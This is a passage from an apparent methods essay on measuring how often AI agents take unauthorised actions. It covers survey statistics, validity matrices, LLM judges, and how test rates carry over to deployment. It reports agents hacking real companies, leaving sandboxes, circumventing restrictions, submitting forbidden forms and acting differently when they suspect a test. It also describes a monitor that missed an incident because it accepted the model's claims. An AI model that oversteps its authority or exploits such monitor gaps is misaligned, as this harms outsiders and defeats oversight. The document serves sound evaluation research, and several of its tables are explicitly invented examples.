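Both survey results are therefore compatible with agents that each have a 99 percent chance of getting through the year without an overstep, and also with much worse agents. If every company had only 10 agents, a share of 50 percent would imply that each agent had a 6.7 percent chance of an overstep per year. In the Salt survey, 60 percent of respondents said their organisation ran more than 10 agents, which leaves a wide range of possible values. Agents at one company often share a model and the same permissions, so their oversteps tend to cluster. This concentrates incidents in fewer companies, so a given share of companies implies a higher average chance per agent than the formula gives.

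The formula also shows how survey results could worsen while agents improve. If companies go from 10 agents to 70 and the yearly chance of an incident per agent falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the share of companies with an incident triples, from 9.6 to 29.6 percent. When companies run very many agents, the share is also insensitive to improvement. With 300 agents each, halving the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the share only from 95 to 78 percent. Surveyors could avoid much of this problem by asking each company how many agents it ran during the year and how many of them had a confirmed unauthorised action.

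## Convergent and discriminant evidence: testing what an indicator tracks

Nobody has an accurate count of unauthorised actions by AI systems to check an indicator against. Researchers can still test an indicator by looking at how it correlates with other measures, or by changing one thing in an experiment and seeing whether the indicator responds.

Convergent evidence is a correlation between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a weak correlation between measures of different constructs. Overstepping most needs to be distinguished from ordinary error, meaning a mistake that stays within the agent's authority, such as a wrong total in a report. Careless agents may do a lot of both, and both show up in the same logs, so a supposed measure of overstepping can mostly measure incompetence.

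### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to examine both kinds of evidence together. It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends partly on the trait and partly on the procedure used to measure it. Two scores can agree because they reflect the same trait or because they come from the same procedure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods.

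Suppose researchers use two methods to score 100 agents for overstepping and for ordinary error. An AI grader reads the transcripts of the test runs, and a simple program checks the action logs against written lists of permitted actions and correct results. The table gives invented correlations between the four scores. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each score is when the researchers repeat the measurement.

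| | Overstepping (grader) | Error (grader) | Overstepping (log check) | Error (log check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping (grader) | (0.90) | | | |
| Error (grader) | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
| Overstepping (log check) | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Error (log check) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.87) |

Campbell and Fiske first require two measures of the same trait to correlate clearly above zero. The correlation of 0.25 for overstepping meets this requirement with 100 agents, though it would not with 40. Second, it should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, and it is slightly higher than those, which are 0.20 and 0.18. Third, it should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but it is far lower than those, which are 0.60 and 0.55. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations under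 every method, which can be checked only with at least three traits.

In this example, the grader's overstepping score correlates much more strongly with the same grader's error score than with the other measure of overstepping, so the scores depend more on the method than on the trait being measured. Perhaps an untidy transcript leads the grader to lower every mark. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Campbell and Fiske mention an early case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63.

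The 0.60 could also reflect a real link, if careless agents both overstep and make mistakes. But a real link should appear across methods as well, and the grader's overstepping score correlates only 0.18 with the log check's error score. Random measurement error doesn't explain the low 0.25 either, since correcting for the two reliabilities raises it only to 0.29. (Recent work by Marsh et al. extends the matrix to latent correlations, which allow for such error.)

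If a new model made fewer ordinary mistakes, its overstepping score on this grader would probably fall even if it exceeded its authority as often as before. A developer who relied on the score could easily conclude, wrongly, that the new model overstepped less.

Real matrices often look like this. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of pupils' courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske thought most psychologists would find the evidence in their review poorer than expected.

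They also describe reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between measurements made by the most similar methods possible, and validity is agreement between measurements made by the most different methods possible. Two AI graders built on the same model are close to the reliability end, so their agreement adds little evidence of validity.

### A judge that agrees with itself

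*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how far apart the two ends can be. It used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and can change a database, subject to a written policy. Two models attempted 90 tasks repeatedly, with and without safeguards, for 2,160 episodes in total.

Im scored every episode in several ways. The benchmark's "native" scoring compares the agent's actions and the final database with a known right answer. An AI judge reads the transcript and decides whether the episode succeeded, as companies do when they have no known right answer. A third method, the boundary check, compares only whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

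The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2 percent of episodes but matched native scoring in only 56.2 percent. Both figures overstate its performance because it passed about 96 percent of all episodes. A judge that passed 96 percent at random would give the same verdict both times in about 92 percent of episodes, and one that passed every episode would match native scoring in 53.4 percent.

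Neither method is a gold standard for whether the agent had authority to act, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the scores. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 episodes the agent had made a forbidden change. In one of these, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel, the agent cancelled it, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 episodes, whether or not it had the policy document.

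The boundary check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was to be expected, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the task had not called for a change, and the check flags every such episode. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent's decision about the database was wrong. The check caught 24 of these, and native scoring caught 40. In most of the cases the check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

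Policy compliance is the closest of the three labels to unauthorised action. Every evaluator's agreement with the human labels on compliance (0.595 to 0.672) was lower than the 0.688 that a rule calling every episode compliant would have scored. But the human labels are also unreliable here. Im and a colleague labelled the episodes, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.31, even after they had discussed their criteria and labelled the episodes again. These data therefore can't show which evaluator best recognises policy violations. They also include actions that customers requested, such as the cancelled reservation, which are unauthorised but not clearly autonomous.

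One of the safeguards shows how an indicator can lack discriminant evidence. Before the agent changed the database, a verifier read an abridged record of the conversation and could reject the change. The record kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In two episodes that Im traced, the verifier rejected legitimate requests because the record was missing the order status or the customer's authentication. Database replies exceeded 800 characters in 59.4 percent of cases in the shop and 27.5 percent at the airline. Yet without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in only 0.8 percent of the shop's episodes, compared with 19.3 percent of the airline's. The verifier's rejections could therefore have reflected the length of database replies rather than overstepping.

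### From chat answers to agents' behaviour

Questionnaires are another method for the matrix. Researchers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do or which action is ethical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model behaves.

In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has the opportunity to copy itself secretly, then asks, "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" A deployed agent would find the same news in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and file listings, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself.

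The inference from questionnaire to agent requires the model's answers to carry over when developers add a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. (It also requires behaviour to carry over from one situation to another, which is a problem for most tests.) Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences that could break the link:

- An agent receives a long and messy stream of information instead of a short description.
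- It composes its own actions instead of choosing from a few options.
- It acts over many steps and adapts to the results.
- The scaffold changes how the model plans and what it remembers.

They support this with evidence that small changes in wording can considerably alter a model's answers, and that agents often carry out harmful requests that the same models refuse in chat. They also cite a study in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call their case preliminary and the question open.

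Their argument is a good reason to demand evidence before using questionnaire scores to predict behaviour, but it does not show that the two are unrelated. Much of the evidence concerns capabilities or harmful requests from users, neither of which bears directly on what agents do unasked. A direct test would question many models about a set of situations, observe how they act in those same situations, and correlate the results.

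The closest available figures come from *ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025), which tested thirteen small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in ten simulated roles such as coding assistant and delivery drone. Each agent had tools and a set of rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and faced 14 illegitimate requests, most of which used a trick such as false urgency or a claim to be the administrator. The score is the share of these requests that the model blocked.

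The same models also took two chat tests. One measured whether they followed custom rules, such as a ban on discussing motorcycles. The other measured whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract content that any model should refuse to give, such as instructions for building a bomb. The table presents the results in Campbell and Fiske's terms. The middle correlation is calculated from the published scores.

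| Scores compared across the 13 models | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Custom rules with tools, custom rules in chat | Trait | 0.67 |
| Custom rules in chat, jailbreaks in chat | Method | 0.09 |
| Custom rules with tools, jailbreaks in chat | Neither | −0.38 |

Compared with the other two correlations, the 0.67 looks more like convergent evidence, and it is much stronger than the 0.25 in the invented matrix. Hazan and colleagues instead take it as proof that the tests of custom rules measure distinct capabilities. The 0.67 correlation suggests that a chat test can provide some information about agents, at least if it records whether the model follows a rule and not just what the model says it would do.

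With only thirteen models, these correlations are uncertain. The 95 percent range for the 0.67 runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, and for the −0.38 from about −0.77 to 0.22, so the true correlation with jailbreak resistance could be zero. The negative sign also depends on the three Llama models, which resisted more than 90 percent of the jailbreaks but only 35 to 54 percent of the attacks on their rules during tool use. Among the other ten models, the correlation is +0.65.

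Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* quotes Hazan as saying that resisting jailbreaks and following an operator's rules are "not inherently contradictory". He suspects that training a model heavily on one kind of safety can degrade another, but calls this only an assumption. The Llama results show that a model can resist jailbreaks very well and still break its operator's rules, but not that jailbreak resistance makes agents less obedient.

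The ASTRA score also has problems with discriminant validity. It treats ordinary errors as violations, such as calling a tool that does not exist or passing a tool the wrong parameters. Because the score counts only blocked attacks, a model that refused every request would get full marks. Every attack comes from a user or from text planted in a tool's reply, so the score measures resistance to manipulation more than what agents do on their own initiative.

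### Nineteen studies rated for validity

Uuk and colleagues asked similar questions about 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Some studies concern several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs to rate.

Three of the researchers rated each pair on three dimensions. They use construct validity to mean whether the study measures the property and not something similar. Content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of the property, and external validity is whether the results hold outside the experiment. They rated each dimension "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was final.

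Fixed rules turned the ratings into a judgement of each study. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". At least two "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. In all other cases, the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Across all studies, a property could be "highly plausible" only if no study provided usable evidence against it, and it became "speculative" if weak evidence for and against it was about equal.

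The table shows the results, with the number of studies for and against each property. The last two columns come from a sensitivity analysis in which Uuk and colleagues estimated what stricter or more lenient raters would have concluded.

| Property | For | Against | Judgement | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
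| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (a goal that fitted training but is wrong elsewhere) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training or a task rewards behaviour) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
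| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study supported a positive judgement stronger than "weakly plausible". To reach "highly plausible", a study needed a "reasonable" rating for both construct and content validity, because none of the 25 pairs received one for external validity. Five positive results had reasonable construct validity, but none had reasonable content validity. The only study with both found evidence against situational awareness.

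The low content ratings reflect how narrow the experiments were. Both studies of self-preservation put models in artificial situations that made a threat to their goals or preferences obvious. In one, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the results may show problem-solving or role-play rather than a drive to survive. Neither study tested for subtler behaviour, such as gradually acquiring resources.

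Discriminant evidence was also weak. A model may recognise a test because it saw the questions in training, without understanding its own situation. Scores on one test of situational awareness correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge exam.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, since nobody should let a model spread across real companies' servers to see whether it can. If so, evidence about those properties could stay weak even as the danger grew.

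The rating method has its own problems. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the 75 scores, but they would have agreed on about 49 percent by chance, because 78.7 percent of individual ratings were "proceed with caution". Fleiss' kappa was low, at 0.24, but a statistic designed for lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The raters seldom disagreed by much, but they agreed only slightly about which studies deserved a rating other than "proceed with caution". They also had access to AI-generated lists of possible validity problems, which could have made their ratings more similar.

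For both content validity and external validity, 24 of the 25 final scores were "proceed with caution". Scores this uniform cannot separate good studies from mediocre ones, so the differences between studies come almost entirely from the construct validity ratings.

The headline finding, that no study supports a strong positive judgement, also depends on very few votes. Two positive studies of deception, one by Greenblatt and colleagues and one by Järviniemi and Hubinger, were each one vote short of "highly plausible", so a single changed vote would have overturned the finding. The overall judgement of deception would probably have stayed the same, because of the one study against it. The "highly implausible" result on situational awareness was just as fragile, since it rested on two votes, each split two to one.

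The aggregation rules give little weight to the amount of evidence. Goal misgeneralisation is rated "weakly plausible" on the basis of one study, and Uuk and colleagues doubt whether that study measured goal misgeneralisation. Deception, with six positive studies, gets the same label. The sensitivity analysis varies how strict the raters are but keeps these rules fixed. Uuk and colleagues say that validating the rules would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is, and no such standard exists.

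The properties judged are mostly capabilities that would make overstepping more dangerous or harder to stop, and none of the eight judgements measures unauthorised action.

### Changing only the authority

Correlations don't establish what causes a score, but experiments can provide stronger evidence. In line with Borsboom's causal account, researchers can vary the attribute and observe whether the indicator changes.

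Suppose an agent copies a company's files to a new server and then deletes the originals. Researchers prepare two versions of the transcript. In one, the user's instructions include "delete the originals afterwards", and in the other they include "keep the originals". The task, the tools and the agent's actions are identical. The researchers do the same for 200 transcripts and have an AI grader flag unauthorised actions. The table shows three possible results, with invented figures.

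| Flagged when authorised | Flagged when unauthorised | What the grader responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 88% | Authority |
| 85% | 88% | Deletion |
| 4% | 7% | Hardly anything in these transcripts |

The test depends on the gap between the two columns. A grader that flags more unauthorised actions is no better if it also flags more authorised ones. Im found this when giving the policy document to the strongest judge in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge then failed 51 of the 53 episodes with a wrong decision about the database, up from 34, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right, up from 11. The policy made the judge stricter but less able to tell good episodes from bad, as the gap between the two failure rates shrank from 44 to 23 percentage points.

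The researchers also need a control in which they change a sentence without changing anyone's authority, for example by renaming the new server. Otherwise they can't rule out that the grader is reacting to a word like "keep" rather than to the change in authority. They have to write or edit the transcripts themselves, because a live agent would usually follow the instruction and leave the originals alone.

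The same idea works for other indicators. Researchers could test an incident list's classifier on pairs of posts that differ only in whether the screenshot shows the user granting permission. A survey company could ask half of its respondents about confirmed unauthorised actions and the other half about actions that were "unintended, unexpected or unauthorised", to see how much of the result comes from the wording.

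### Misunderstanding or inclination

Another experiment keeps the agent's authority the same and varies how clearly the user states it. A user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, where any reasonable user would want only temporary files deleted. The instruction is "free up some space" in the first version and "delete only the temporary files" in the second. The researchers run each version 1,000 times, and the share of runs flagged for overstepping falls from 12 percent to 3 percent.

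A drop of nine percentage points is far too large to be chance. The obvious explanation is that about three quarters of the flags arose because the agent misunderstood ambiguous instructions. Those deletions still exceeded its authority, but clearer instructions would prevent most of them. The earlier result for Claude Code, which overstepped more often without a statement of scope, may have the same explanation.

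But a clear rule can also deter. An agent might understand that the user wants to keep the other files, delete them anyway as long as nobody has forbidden it, and refrain once somebody has. This behaviour would produce the same fall from 12 to 3 percent and would be much more worrying, because no user can forbid everything in advance.

A third condition can separate the two explanations by giving the agent the information without the rule. The instruction is again "free up some space", but the file listing now describes the other files as "current project, in use until March", and the agent reads this listing before it deletes anything. The agent can work out the limit, though nobody has stated a prohibition.

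| Condition | Flags if the agent misunderstood | Flags if only an explicit rule deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 12% | 12% |
| Vague instruction with information about the files | About 3% | About 12% |
| Explicit rule | 3% | 3% |

A result in between would suggest that both contributed. At 6 percent, for example, information would account for six of the nine points and the explicit rule for the other three. The researchers should check the logs to confirm that the agent read the descriptions. They could also add a condition that keeps the explicit rule but gives the agent reason to believe that nobody will check the logs. If overstepping rose again and the agent believed the set-up, the risk of being caught would have been part of what deterred it.

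That leaves the 3 percent, or 30 runs, in which the agent overstepped despite the explicit rule. Some of these may be slips, such as a misread file path. Slips should not favour the agent's task, so the researchers can test for this by putting equal numbers of very large and very small protected files on the drive. Only deleting the large ones frees up useful space. Carelessness would be a good explanation if the agent deleted a large file in 15 of the 30 runs and a small one in the other 15, but it would be very hard to believe if the agent deleted a large file in 28 of them.

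## Extrapolation: from test runs to deployed systems

Developers and governments test AI agents mostly to find out how they will behave once deployed. A violation rate describes only the runs that produced it, so a claim about deployment also needs a reason to expect the same behaviour there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity challenge of July 2026, in which one agent used false identities, is a good example because AISI published the test conditions along with the results.

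### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to see what the models could do without them. Reviewers found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

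Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 percent, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the result. But some runs affected others. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A number of runs also shared a faulty prompt, which led the agent to treat the challenge as having no legitimate solution. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 percent.

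The 19 actions need to be treated separately from the 10 runs. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6 actions per 100 runs, which is easy to misread as 15.6 percent of runs. The number of actions also depends partly on how the person compiling the list separates one action from the next. For example, one of the two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol consisted of reusing the token, trying to get around account and request limits, and registering accounts with outside providers, which another reviewer might have listed as three actions.

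The share of runs that contain a violation can depend on how long the runs last. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 moves against its permitted target before it came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. A test that stopped after 1,000 moves would have recorded no violation. Short tests may therefore underestimate the violation rate of agents that work overnight.

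Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and Sol took two. Comparing the models also requires the number of runs each had.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

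If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol about one time in 50. The totals of 17 and two could not have shown this without the number of runs. If AISI had done 110 runs with Mythos 5 and only 10 with Sol, the same counts of nine runs and one run would have given rates of 8 percent for Mythos 5 and 10 percent for Sol.

### Neither a forecast nor a ceiling

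Suppose that one deployed session in 100,000 resembles AISI's challenge, with a hacking task, open internet access and no classifiers. A violation rate of 8.2 percent in those sessions would add about 0.8 violations per million deployed sessions, while a rate of only 0.01 percent in all other sessions would add about 100. The overall violation rate in deployment would then depend almost entirely on sessions that AISI did not try to reproduce.

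AISI's permissive conditions would make 8.2 percent an upper bound for deployed systems only if every difference between the test and deployment made violations less likely in deployment. Cyber classifiers do make some violations less likely, but they detect hacking, and an agent can delete a customer's files without hacking. A deployed agent may also have passwords and company data that the range did not contain. In the separate test of Claude Code on harmless tasks, the rate of minor oversteps exceeded this bound, reaching 17.1 percent without a statement of scope. AISI declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

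Anthropic's later disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), shows that models can overstep even when the task does not involve hacking. It groups Claude's actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. The cases come from evaluations and from use inside Anthropic, so they do not show how often customers encounter such behaviour. Anthropic considers them much less severe than its earlier incidents.

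Some of the examples are closer to office work than to AISI's challenge. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a model that got an error while using a university's scientific analysis tool, then exploited a flaw in a script to run commands on the server. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the same model submitted another form it had been told not to submit, because it wrongly expected a further confirmation page.

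These examples show agents overstepping in a wider range of conditions, but their number is a poor measure of how often agents overstep. ITmedia also reports that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which reveals rare behaviour. An action with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in each run has about a 10 percent chance of occurring at least once in 100 runs, and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. A developer that tests more will therefore have more cases to disclose, even if its models are no worse.

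### Rates that change with the scenario

AISI's next published test took place entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with cyber classifiers off, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. The confidence interval for each rate again depends on the number of runs. For a rate of 29.2 percent, the interval would be 15 to 49 percent with 7 violations in 24 runs, but 26 to 32 percent with 292 in 1,000.

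OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace settings. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, criticises OpenAI for leaving independent findings of simulated attacks out of the launch announcement, although the system card included them.

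Both results can be correct. Astra may behave better in an office and worse in a hacking exercise. It is also much better at hacking, and AISI's figures count completed attacks. To use invented figures, if both models attempted the attack in 35 percent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 83 percent of its attempts and Sol in 18 percent, the completion rates would be about 29 and 6 percent despite equal propensity. Counts of attempts would show whether the models' propensities differed.

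Anthropic's September assessment directly compares scenarios. After the incidents, the company built three simulated tests on the same software and ran eight of its models through each. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation for four of the models.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
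| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that an agent should not leave. The last scenario imitates the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate of the four models in the first scenario and the highest in the second. Because the order of models can change this much between two simulations from the same company, a ranking from one of them is weak evidence about the order in deployment.

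The absolute rates are no easier to extrapolate to deployment. Anthropic thinks they are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor ran the tests and actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorisation arise in deployment. Neither problem weakens the narrower conclusion that these models can behave this way. In related case studies of misaligned agents, Anthropic says it aims to find "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats, which requires examples rather than a rate.

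### Large denominators

Searches of past test runs cover many more runs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. One incident spanned four runs, so the three incidents involved six runs, or 0.004 percent of those reviewed. That is about one two-thousandth of AISI's 8.2 percent.

The difference between the two rates is weak evidence about the models, because the rates cover different kinds of runs and incidents. All of AISI's runs had internet access by design. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which access was possible, but the incidents happened only where a configuration error had connected a supposedly offline exercise to the internet. If 2,000 of the runs had that error, the rate among them would be 0.3 percent. Anthropic also counted only break-ins to real systems, whereas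 AISI included less serious actions.

Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. That search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. This is about one run per 69 million transcripts. But many of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity to attack anyone, and one run with subagents can produce several transcripts. Including such transcripts lowers the rate even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change. The wider search still makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked other severe cases.

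### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test rate too low if the model behaves better when observed, or too high if the model takes more risks because it treats the situation as unreal. In the invented figures below, each agent suspects it is being tested in 60 percent of test runs and 5 percent of deployed sessions.

| | Violations when it suspects a test | Violations otherwise | Test rate | Deployment rate |
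|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that behaves better when watched | 2% | 10% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Agent that takes risks when nothing seems real | 20% | 1% | 12.4% | 2.0% |

The first agent looks safer in the test and is almost five times worse in use.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise fits the second pattern. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they said, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

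There is less evidence here that models behave better when observed. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the original incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that the model responds to who is watching, though it concerns what the model said afterwards rather than how it acted. Anthropic also warns that more capable models may recognise tests and behave better in them.

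Harmful actions in simulations are relevant to deployment, even if the model treats them as role-play, because a deployed agent could mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the original Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may make its models more likely to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

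A model's statements also don't settle what it believes. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. By then, its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from partway through the incident with altered evidence about whether the environment was real. Stronger signs that it was real hardly changed the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

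The same technique gave a different result for Opus 4.7. When restarted from the original transcript, the model went on to act against the real company in about 69 percent of runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and a note in the user's instructions forbidding access cut it to zero. Making a test more realistic would therefore have little effect on this model's rate, but changing the stated permissions could change it completely.

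### What a clean result allows

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a violation. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so any higher rate would make a clean result unlikely. A convenient approximation, the rule of three, is:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

A two-sided interval, like those for AISI's models, gives a slightly higher limit. Over ten million sessions, a rate of 1 percent would mean 100,000 violations, and the clean result is compatible with any number from zero to about that many. To lower the limit to one violation per million runs, the testers would need about three million clean runs, and the result would still apply only to the conditions of the test.

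Repeated scenarios weaken the result further. If the 300 runs consist of 20 scenarios run 15 times each, and each scenario turns out the same way every time, the limit is about 14 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the testers would have noticed a violation. If their monitor catches 40 percent of violations, 300 clean runs count as only 120, and the limit rises to 2.5 percent. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, apparently because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, it flagged about 50 percent.

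Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Calculating an upper limit on the rate of such breakouts would require the number of runs, the share in which the model had a reason to break out, and the monitors' sensitivity to such attempts.

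Safeguards can also have perfect test records. Anthropic tested its detection and blocking tools on the cases in its October report, and the tools blocked every case, according to The Tribune. If there had been ten cases, a tool that misses a quarter of violations would still have had about a 6 percent chance of a perfect score. New violations may also differ from the ones the developers had seen.

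### Connecting test rates to use

None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Recent safety measures could make high ratings harder to achieve. Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. This protects outsiders but moves more testing into simulations, which models may recognise.

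A better test would start from what people ask agents to do. Researchers could draw a random sample of deployed sessions, with the users' permission, and rebuild the tasks with dummy data. The agents should get the same tools, account permissions, instructions and working time as in deployment. Oversampling rare but dangerous situations is useful as long as the researchers weight the results by how often each situation occurs.

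Tests also need the same safeguards as deployment, because no single discount can correct for missing safeguards in every model. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through the classifier that screens an agent's proposed actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of those of an unreleased research model. Replaying transcripts also doesn't show how an agent reacts to a block. In a limited number of restarts, Mythos 5 often tried another route, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Measuring the rate of harmful effects therefore requires running the agents with the safeguards on.

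Even results from a closely matched test need to be compared with monitoring data from deployment, in the same units. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time in coding tests where it continued from a transcript prepared by the testers. It also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of individual responses. These figures are compatible because they cover different behaviours and a session can contain hundreds of responses. At 0.01 percent per response, about 5 percent of sessions with 500 independent responses would contain a circumvention.

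With common units, researchers could predict the number of violations for several agents and compare the predictions with what monitors detect. The invented figures below assume a million deployed sessions, 2,000 of which give the agent an opportunity to overstep. The observed numbers are corrected for false alarms and missed cases.

| Agent | Test rate | Predicted violations | Observed, first outcome | Observed, second outcome |
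|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10 | 31 | 44 |
| B | 1.0% | 20 | 58 | 19 |
| C | 2.0% | 40 | 122 | 33 |

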